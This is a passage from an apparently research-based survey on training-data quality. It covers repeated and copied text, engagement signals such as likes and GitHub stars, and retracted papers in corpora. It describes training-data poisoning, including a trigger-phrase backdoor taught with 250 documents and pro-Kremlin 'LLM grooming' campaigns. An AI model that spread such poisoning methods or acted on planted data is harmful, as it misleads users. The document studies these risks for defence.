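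If the sites printed the release without checking it, the 90 pages are little more evidence than one page. The share after deduplication is then about right, since it counts one source against ten. If 90 reporters had each tested the product and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be strong evidence, and deduplication would rightly keep their differently worded reports. But it also keeps the retellings in the example, although no one checked anything. Wording alone isn't enough to distinguish repetition from independent confirmation, so some algorithms try to estimate which sources copy from others and discount them.

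### Frequency, consistency and truth in training experiments

A larger share of the corpus matters only if it changes the model. Early work focused on whether a model knows a fact at all. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites Elazar and colleagues (2022) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) for the finding that a model's accuracy on a fact rises with how often related documents appear in training. Repetition therefore helps models learn obscure but true facts.

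Repetition also affects which things a model ranks as popular. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain two Olmo models. They then ranked the names by repeatedly asking each model which of two was more popular. The counts had a correlation of 0.74 with the smaller model's rankings and 0.80 with the larger model's. Among the rarest names of each type, the counts still had a correlation of 0.31 with the larger model's rankings, but only 0.10 with visits to the corresponding Wikipedia pages.

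The overall correlations are probably stronger than they would be for a typical set of names, because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type. They also conclude that the models' answers track training frequency more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't establish this directly, because they compare the answers and Wikipedia visits with training frequency but not with each other. Frequency is also a sensible guide to popularity, so this is a weak test of whether repetition misleads a model.

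#### When the correct answer and the error compete

Krestnikov studied direct contradictions, mainly by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Format and frequency were equal, so only the structure of the errors differed.

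The choice of measure turned out to matter a great deal. Researchers often check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. If errors take ten forms, however, a model that merely reproduces the training frequencies gives 50 per cent to the correct answer and 5 per cent to each error, and it passes every such test without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

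share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution))

Here are the results for models with 86 million parameters.

| Wrong solutions in training | Correct solution's share | Share if the model only matched frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 59.0% | 50% |
| One error per problem, always from the same false rule | 48.8% | 50% |
| Two random errors per problem | 44.9% | 33.3% |
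| Four random errors per problem | 36.1% | 20% |

At equal frequency, the correct solution had a modest advantage over scattered errors but none over a consistent false rule. The 48.8 per cent figure reflects the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, and it rises to 49.3 per cent when lengths match. When random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the model still gave the correct solution more probability than its frequency alone would predict. When solutions following a false rule outnumbered correct ones, the model preferred the false solution, in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the training text followed the false rule and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did.

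The advantage over random errors did not always appear. On the main corpus it appeared only at 86 million parameters, although on a second corpus it was already present at 12 million. In a related experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share stayed between 54 and 57 per cent against random errors and close to 50 against a consistent rule. Models can also favour the truth over a consistent error, as they did with one false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

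An earlier version of the paper included the claim that models prefer correct answers because a correct system takes less information to store. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim because the results of the two experiments behind it were mainly due to the flaw in comparing one answer with one error. A newer test used errors that varied but followed a pattern the model could learn. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43 per cent, but the model still assigned it nearly twice the probability of the wrong solution that the pattern selected. The fall may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false pattern.

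A test on Wikipedia paragraphs, which are closer to ordinary prose than arithmetic is, gave a similar result. When one name consistently replaced another in half the training paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", models preferred the genuine paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. For the press release, this suggests that the danger comes from the sameness of the ninety accounts as well as their number, since ninety accounts that each got the fact wrong in a different way would do less harm.

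#### An internal signal for truth

Researchers can often separate true statements from false ones by looking at a language model's internal activity, which might suggest that a model can discount repeated falsehoods by itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this signal could arise because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to more falsehoods.

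In one experiment, researchers trained a very small model on sequences with two facts each, in the style of "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both facts were correct in 99 per cent of sequences, and both answers were random in the rest. The model memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of training, but its internal activity did not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches. It then began to lower its confidence in the second memorised answer whenever the first fact was wrong. Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model from Meta, behaved in a compatible way, with the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones.

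In this experiment, however, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If many copies made a false answer the most common one, a model that learned in the same way would presumably treat the correction as suspect. Ravfogel and colleagues also used random wrong answers, the kind that Krestnikov found easiest for models to resist.

Their evidence from real text is weaker than one might expect from the small model. In a set of labelled news articles, events marked "certainly false" occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label normally marks events that an article presents as not having happened, as in "the talks did not take place". An entirely accurate article can contain many such statements.

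### Flooding the web with repeated claims

Some organisations appear to repeat claims online to influence language models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model whose developers filter the network out of their data, says that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 as a coordinated system of over 190 sites. Later investigators found that it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, and concluded that it apparently aimed to reach training data rather than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard found that the network writes nothing original and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Deduplication should therefore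 remove many of its articles, but not translated copies.

It is unclear whether the network has affected any model's training, partly because much of the evidence concerns web search. A chatbot that looks up an answer can repeat a false article that its model never trained on. *TildeOpen LLM* cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

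The two audits used different prompts, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. Alyukov and colleagues call their study small and find little evidence of grooming. They attribute the references to such sites to "data voids", subjects on which a search turns up few reliable pages. On such a subject, a flood of pages only has to outnumber the few other pages about it.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined training data directly in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models. Yet even if a single monthly release held all 40,000 pages, they would make up one page in 50,000 before filtering or deduplication. The effect would have to come from narrow subjects on which little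 else exists. DFRLab could not test for it because the model it examined, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained only on text up to December 2023.

DFRLab's tests of older material gave mixed results. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times. The model also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release nearly verbatim. But DFRLab recovered nothing from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of pages from a campaign is thus a poor guide to what a model memorises, and repetition of a single text may matter more. It is uncertain whether the repeated captures explain the RT result, since Meta deduplicates its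 data and other sites may have carried the article. A model that can reproduce an article also does not necessarily repeat its claims when answering questions.

DFRLab cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to teach models with up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase. Nothing else in the training data contradicted that association, whereas a false claim about a war usually appears alongside competing accounts.

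The best evidence that repeated political messages can change a model comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, they found 3.1 million documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. That is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, and about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. CulturaX's developers had already removed near-duplicates, so a lot of overlapping text evidently survives deduplication.

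Waight and colleagues then tested the effect by further pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They compared the effect of training on scripted articles with that of training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and topics, and on a random sample of Chinese text from CulturaX. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles did so most. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on random Chinese text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and referred to "people's democracy".

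This shows that such text can shift a model's answers when the model is trained on it in concentrated form. The experiment does not show how much effect remains in ordinary training, where the text is mixed with trillions of other tokens. For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Waight and colleagues found that these models, given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state-coordinated media, completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, chatbots also described governments more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Differences in culture or what people write about could explain part of the pattern, and the team acknowledges that no single result is decisive.

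Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been an unintended side effect of media control meant for human readers. It is also hard to remove by blocking websites. Blocking works regardless of how articles are worded, and the TildeOpen developers use it to exclude domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network's. But in the Chinese corpus, only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, and the rest had already spread to other sites.

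## Likes, shares, votes and stars: whether attention favours poor content

Links and copies can accumulate without anyone reading the text. A like, share, vote or star usually comes from a person who has at least seen it, so these reactions might be better evidence that a text is worth training on, depending on what people react to. Most of the research comes from social media, where platforms count reactions, and a few groups have trained models on text they selected by engagement.

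### False stories and their audiences

The best-known study is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). It traced rumours on Twitter that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), who reuse the data in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, report that it covers about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving over 3 million users.

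False rumours spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category, according to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field. True cascades rarely reached over 1,000 users, but the top 1 per cent of false ones did, and false news reached the same number of people six times as fast. The contrast comes from a minority of rumours, though. DeVerna and colleagues had to drop 84,221 cascades, about two thirds of the total, because nobody had retweeted them. The data also covers only stories that a fact-checker chose to examine, which may not resemble news in general.

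Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed how the stories spread by matching true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Stanford News (2021) explains that if two stories had both reached 100 people, the pattern of resharing did not show which one was false. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

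This matters for attempts to detect false news by its pattern of spread, but it changes little for data weighting. A share count records a cascade's size, and the difference in size remains. Even a small difference in infectiousness can produce a large one in size. Suppose each person who posts a story prompts R others to share it, on average. When R is below 1, the expected number of posts is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

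A story with R = 0.90 averages 10 posts, and one with R = 0.95 averages 20.

Size is also the more reliable measure, because researchers can count posts without knowing who passed a story to whom. Twitter's data attributes every reshare to the original poster, so they have to guess the path a story took. When DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the cascades with a different set of reasonable guesses, the two versions of a large cascade had less than a fifth of their links in common.

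Other studies mostly agree that false content gets more attention per item:

- *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examines single shares and controls for the size of the cascade. Falsehood still predicted more retweets, with a coefficient of 0.186. That is about 20 per cent more if the model uses a log scale, as models of counts usually do.
- *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) compares replies to true and false content during Chile's protests and the Covid pandemic. False content took two hours to reach a size that true content took six hours to reach. The trees of replies differed clearly in size (p about 0.01), but the differences in depth and breadth fell short of the usual threshold for significance.
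- *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, on the 2017 French presidential election, found an average of 27.3 shares for each fake story and 7.12 for each article debunking one. Its count of debunks may be too low, because it could have missed those published outside *Le Monde*.

The French study also found evidence pointing the other way, as only 4,888 of 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000, shared a link to a known fake story. (The paper's figure of 0.081 per cent is ten times too high.) *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found far more in the United States. Fake news made up 10 per cent of the tweets that linked to a news outlet, and extremely biased news made up another 15 per cent.

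The damage from weighting by attention depends on how common false stories are as well as on how much attention each one gets. If a fraction f of stories are false and each gets r times as many shares as a true one, weighting every story by its shares gives

false share = f·r / (1 − f + f·r)

With r = 4, a collection that is 10 per cent false becomes 31 per cent false, while one that is 0.1 per cent false becomes only 0.4 per cent false.

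*Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) found a similar pattern in science. It compared 3,851 papers that were later retracted with papers from the same journals that had similar publication years, numbers of authors and author impact. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication on social media, in the news and on reference sites. Attention may have led to some of the retractions, because people are more likely to find errors in a widely read paper. Tweets about the retracted papers were also more often critical, but critical tweets raise a simple tweet count as much as favourable ones do.

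### Negative headlines and ranked feeds

False stories might attract attention because of their emotional tone. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* and *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), which uses data from the Chinese platform Weibo, both offer this kind of explanation. If they are right, engagement favours emotional content, and therefore false stories too.

The best causal evidence on tone is about clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded which ones they clicked. For the main analysis, the researchers filtered 22,743 of these trials by rules set in advance and kept 12,448, with about 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

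In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so one negative word would move the average rate from 1.39 to about 1.42 per cent. The competing headlines belonged to the same story, so the effect comes from the wording and not from bad news being more important. The effect is small, and a headline's length mattered more than its tone. A negative headline can also be accurate. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a pattern in the same direction for sharing.

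Platforms add their own bias, because people can react only to what they are shown. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered audit comparing Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They trace the mismatch between the ranked feed and users' stated values to engagement itself.

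A post's like count therefore depends on how many people the platform showed it to, as well as how they responded. Neither ranking study measured whether the promoted posts were false. Overall, attention seems to favour emotional and divisive text, and it probably also favours false stories among those that fact-checkers examine. These findings don't show whether such text harms a model.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

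Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with about a million public Twitter posts. Their method was continual pretraining, which means further next-word training of a model that is already trained. They used four models that had already learned to follow instructions: Llama3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. (The number gives the parameters in billions.)

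The team defined junk in two ways, each with its own control group:

- **Engagement.** Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none.
- **Content.** GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait, unsupported claims or superficial lifestyle content, and as high-quality if they were accurate and well reasoned. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators in 76 per cent of cases.

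Each condition had 1.22 million tokens, the most the engagement control could supply, and training ran through them three times. Every model was then trained on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers to restore its ability to follow requests.

Junk posts selected by engagement did more harm. To test whether the harm grew with the share of junk, the team trained Llama3 8B on different mixtures of junk and control posts. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, and one of its tasks is to identify the most common words. AdvBench measures compliance with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse.

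| Junk in the mixture | ARC-Challenge | RULER, all tasks | RULER, common words | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 88.8 |

These figures come from the latest version. The project's web page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, still gives the first version's scores for the control, 74.9 on ARC-Challenge and 84.4 on common words.

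More junk generally meant worse results, but the relationship was far from linear. With 20 per cent junk, Llama3 8B did almost as well as with none. Its ARC-Challenge score fell by 2.8 points between no junk and half junk, and by another 12.1 between half junk and all junk.

Llama3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge when trained on pure junk than on pure control data, while the others scored between 3.9 and 6.7 points lower. On RULER, the losses ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3 4B to 20.2 for the smallest model. A much larger model, Llama3 70B, dropped from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge when tested without written reasoning. But the 70B test had no control group, so some of the loss may come from the extra training.

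Training Llama3 8B on posts that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as junk lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 8.9 points, and replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts eliminated the loss. This definition of junk is the closest to a judgement of credibility because it includes misleading claims, but the posts it selected did less damage than those selected by length and engagement.

#### Popularity, length and ordinary posts

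The engagement definition combines popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also tested each one separately. Models trained on posts with more than 500 reactions, whatever their length, scored 54.1 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 70.7 for posts with no engagement. Selecting by length alone produced a smaller gap, with 65.2 for short posts and 75.2 for long ones. On RULER and AdvBench, length mattered more than popularity.

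In later tests, the team trained the same model on random posts from the collection and on C4, a cleaned set of ordinary web pages. The table shows these results alongside the others.

| Text for the extra training | ARC-Challenge | RULER, all tasks | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short and popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
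| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Posts with no engagement | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the model's ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, about half the drop from training on short and popular posts. A tuned model evidently loses some ability when it trains on almost any raw text, so only the rest of the drop from those posts is specific to junk.

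The results for random posts separate the effect of popularity from the effect of training on tweets in general. Fewer than 3 per cent of the posts collected had more than 500 reactions, so a random sample contains few of them. On RULER, random posts still caused about 70 per cent of the gap between the engagement control and junk. Most of that damage therefore comes from training on tweets, which are short, regardless of their popularity. On ARC-Challenge, random posts account for only about a third of the gap, which leaves a larger role for popularity.

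The results for AdvBench are harder to interpret. Random posts made the model riskier than either popular posts or posts with no engagement. Posts with a few reactions might be the cause, or scores might vary a lot between training runs. The tables give single scores without margins of error.

#### What the models lost

The model trained on short and popular posts made most of its ARC-Challenge errors by skipping reasoning. It gave no reasoning for about 75 per cent of the 501 questions it got wrong, compared with 30 per cent of 402 for a model trained on short posts regardless of popularity. This looks partly like brevity learned from tweets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lost 4.6 points on a version of the test that asks for no written reasoning.

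The damage was hard to repair. Training on 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens in total as the junk, still left the model 17.3 points below its original score on ARC-Challenge. Feedback from a stronger model did reduce the skipping to about its original rate. The size of the damage also depended on the training settings. When each training step changed the model a tenth as much, the gap on RULER between control and junk shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

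The study also measured personality traits with a questionnaire. Llama3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 initially, 39.7 after training on control posts, and 75.7 after training on junk posts. Because control posts also raised the score, and Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed close to zero throughout, this result is much weaker than those for reasoning.

#### Limits of the experiment

Short posts from one platform are an unusual kind of training text, and Xing and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to other sites. Their main comparison was also between extremes. Only 2.84 per cent of the posts counted as popular and 1.3 per cent as long, so the comparison leaves out nearly everything in between and does not rule out that a post with 20 likes is better than one with none.

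As in the experiment on Chinese state media, the models had already finished their main training, so the effect of the same text in ordinary training is unknown. No test measured whether the models became more likely to repeat false claims. Short and popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, but nobody checked whether they were less accurate. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of misinformation.

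### Stars on code

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, lets users give a project a star, and several developers of training data have used stars as a sign of quality. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested this by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on Java, JavaScript and Python code. One model used all the code that had passed basic filters, and another used only files from projects with at least five stars. Both trained on 118 billion tokens.

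HumanEval and MBPP are collections of small programming problems. The score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes hidden tests. In the infilling test, the model has to restore a missing line exactly.

| Language | HumanEval, all code | HumanEval, 5+ stars | MBPP, all code | MBPP, 5+ stars | Infilling, all code | Infilling, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
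| Java | 35 | 30 | 54 | 49 | 64 | 54 |
| JavaScript | 33 | 30 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| Python | 36 | 31 | 67 | 63 | 42 | 37 |

The star filter lowered all nine scores but slightly improved the model's descriptions of Python functions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this improvement to a larger share of Python in the filtered data. Removing more near-duplicates raised every score on the programming problems.

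One possible explanation is that the star filter discarded too much. It cut the collection from 268 to 83 gigabytes, so the model saw each remaining file about three times as often. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that the two models diverged early in training, before repetition could have mattered much, and conclude that the filtered code was also lower in quality. A comparison with a model trained on a random 83 gigabytes of the collection would have settled the question.

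GitHub stars may be a poor guide to code quality because they were never meant as reviews. For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente asked 791 developers why they had starred a particular project. Some gave several reasons; about 53 per cent wanted to show appreciation, 51 per cent were bookmarking it for later, and 37 per cent had used it. Borges and Valente warn that selecting projects by stars can favour those with active marketing over those with good engineering. A star also applies to a whole project rather than to the single files a model learns from.

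#### Bought stars

Developers take stars seriously, which gives people a reason to fake them. In the survey by Borges and Valente, 73 per cent of respondents said they consider a project's number of stars before using or contributing to it. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same set of projects within short periods.

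A study of GitHub found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run campaigns to get them. Fake stars never exceeded about 1 per cent of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated in a small number of projects. In July 2024, 16.66 per cent of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had such a campaign. Selecting projects by stars would therefore have brought in far more suspect projects than the overall figure of 1 per cent suggests.

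About 90 per cent of these projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Judging by their names and similar projects still online, He and colleagues think most were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Some 84 per cent were active for less than ten days, so whether they enter a corpus depends on when someone collects the code.

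Fake stars probably don't explain the SantaCoder result, because that code dates from 2022 or earlier and the surge in fake stars came in 2024. They are a greater problem for anyone who filters by stars now. Sellers usually offer at least 50 stars at a time, ten times what the SantaCoder filter required. The detector ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected stars, so it would miss someone who used five friends' accounts to pass a threshold of five.

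### The case for votes

Votes are still useful because they are human judgements that are easy to collect, and they can show interest in a page that an automatic classifier undervalues because of its style. How popularity is measured also matters. Reddit users can vote a link down as well as up, so WebText's threshold of 3 karma required some net approval, and it gave viral pages no extra weight. The Brain Rot study measures popularity by adding likes and replies, so an angry reply counts as much as a like.

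In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), the paper that introduced C4, Raffel and colleagues measured a benefit from votes. They applied the WebText rule to a year of Common Crawl, which left 17 gigabytes of text, and trained the same kind of model on that text and on the 745 gigabytes of C4. The model trained on the smaller dataset scored 84.0 on a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 83.3 for C4, and 81.4 on a reading comprehension test, compared with 80.9. It did very slightly worse on translation into German and French.

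These gains are small, but 17 gigabytes of data matched a dataset more than forty times as large. However, the gains may come from people's choice of which links to submit to Reddit rather than from the votes, because the comparison had no group of submitted pages with low scores. GPT-2's success leaves the same question open, since its developers did not train a matching model on links that had failed the threshold.

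Neither set of results contradicts the Brain Rot study. Reddit's rule selects articles and other pages that people chose to recommend, most of which were written for another purpose. The Brain Rot experiment selected the posts themselves, and only those with exceptional engagement. SantaCoder's rule also has a low threshold, yet it did harm, so a low threshold alone does not make votes useful.

### How much high-engagement text a corpus holds

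Judging how much these findings matter in practice requires knowing how much of a current training corpus is high-engagement text. Developers don't report this proportion, and most would struggle to calculate it because saved web pages rarely include a reliable count of likes or shares. Xing and colleagues say it is hard to estimate because many training mixtures are secret and the proportion depends on crawling, filtering and sampling.

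They calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17 per cent of The Pile, a public corpus from 2020. That figure is a poor estimate of the share of high-engagement posts. It matches the combined share of five of the corpus's 22 parts, and more than half of it comes from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. None of the 22 parts consists of Twitter posts. In the Brain Rot collection, posts with more than 500 reactions account for only 2.86 per cent of the tokens.

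Ordinary web pipelines probably let through few such posts, because many social media sites block Common Crawl and filters often remove very short pages. A company that trains directly on posts from a social network could have a much higher share of them in its data, particularly if it updates an existing model with recent posts. Training on 20 per cent junk did almost no harm to Llama3 8B compared with the control, but the smallest model had already lost 5.4 points on RULER at that level.

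Engagement can also affect a corpus indirectly. A story that spreads on social media may attract links and reprints, which give it more weight through crawling and rehydration. Publishers may also write more of whatever gets clicks, and those articles enter the corpus with no record of the clicks that encouraged them. Researchers could match a sample of a corpus's web addresses to sharing records and compare how the most and least shared pages are filtered and weighted. Checking the pages' accuracy would show whether attention had increased the proportion of false text.

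## Retraction status as a signal

A retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published, is the most specific credibility signal that science produces. It is public, applies to one identifiable document, and comes from the journal that originally vouched for the work. Anyone assembling training data can download the list of retracted papers for free, yet a large scientific corpus still contains thousands of papers that journals had retracted before the corpus was complete. The list also has gaps, because publishers differ widely in how readily and how quickly they retract.

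### Why journals retract papers

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) distinguishes retraction from milder and harsher measures. A journal attaches a correction to a paper with minor errors. It retracts a paper for serious flaws that invalidate the findings or for evidence of misconduct, and usually leaves the paper online with a changed title and a watermark. In the most severe cases, it removes the paper from its website. A journal can also publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while an investigation continues.

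Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose retraction guidelines are the usual standard. COPE revised them in 2025, mainly because of organised fraud, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The grounds for retraction now include the use of paper mills (businesses that fabricate papers and sell them to researchers), fake peer reviewers, authors whose identity nobody can verify, and undisclosed use of AI.

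Retraction notices often give several reasons. Of the 46,087 retractions that Oppenlaender analysed, 39 per cent cited problems with results or conclusions, 31 per cent plagiarism, 26 per cent concerns about data and 23 per cent concerns about peer review. The mix of reasons has changed over time. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, count over 14,000 notices in 2023, a record, and link most of them to fraudulent peer review.

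Most retraction notices do not clearly establish fraud by the authors. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to classify 16,663 notices and identified 1,540 papers, or 9 per cent, as fraudulent because of invented data, manipulated images or a finding of misconduct. The other papers were retracted for honest errors, plagiarism, authorship disputes or publishers' mistakes, or had notices too vague to classify. Some of the papers with vague notices may also be fraudulent.

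### Matching a corpus to the Retraction Watch list

Retraction Watch, a news site, has built the largest database of retractions. Crossref, the organisation with which publishers register their papers, acquired the database in September 2023 and made it free. Until then, the open alternative was the set of retractions that publishers had reported to Crossref. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) puts that set at about 14,000, compared with 43,000 in the Retraction Watch database and about 50,000 in the two combined. Publishers' reports therefore missed more than two thirds of known retractions. The database has since grown to over 66,000, according to Retraction Watch.

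The best way to match a paper is by its DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to each article. Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the documentation for the data, describes a table with one row per notice, which staff update every working day. A developer could use it as follows:

1. Keep only the rows that the table classes as retractions. It also contains corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, in which a journal reverses a retraction.
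2. Put all DOIs in the same format and compare those in the corpus with the DOI of the original paper. A separate column holds the DOI of the notice, and matching on that column by mistake would flag the warning instead of the paper.
3. Where a DOI is missing on either side, compare titles and publication years. Short titles and titles that several papers share are unsafe, and labels such as "RETRACTED:" have to come off first.
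4. Check a sample of the matches by hand.
5. Save the copy of the table, because Crossref's *Ticket of the month* warns that earlier versions are not available for download.

Developers should also check the retractions that publishers register directly, since some of these are missing from the Retraction Watch database.

This procedure works on collections of papers, but much less well on ordinary web text. A DOI identifies the paper, but not the press release, news reports and blog posts that repeated its findings. Those pages keep their full weight after the paper's weight drops to zero, as do the reworded press releases that deduplication misses.

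### Retracted papers in the peS2o corpus

peS2o is a public collection of about 39 million scientific papers and abstracts from the Allen Institute for AI, and it forms part of the institute's larger Dolma corpus. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched it for retracted papers. Gracia preregistered each step, which means writing down the question, the method and the standard for success before running it.

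The search covered 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. peS2o contains nothing published after early January 2023, so all these retractions predate the end of the corpus. Its documents have an identifier from the search engine Semantic Scholar but no DOI. Gracia matched them to the retracted papers by title and year, using only unique titles of at least 30 characters.

The matching rule produced 12,651 matches. In a first check, only 25 of 30 were correct, too few to meet the preregistered standard. Gracia kept the rule but checked 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. At that rate, the matches include about 12,229 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those searched for. The 95 per cent interval is 11,694 to 12,470. This estimate corrects for false matches but not for papers the rule missed because their titles differed, so the true number could be higher.

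In health and biology, peS2o contained about 8,831 of 18,553 retracted papers, or 48 per cent. In the remaining fields, the share was about 17 per cent. One likely reason is that more biomedical papers are free to read, and peS2o draws on open-access work.

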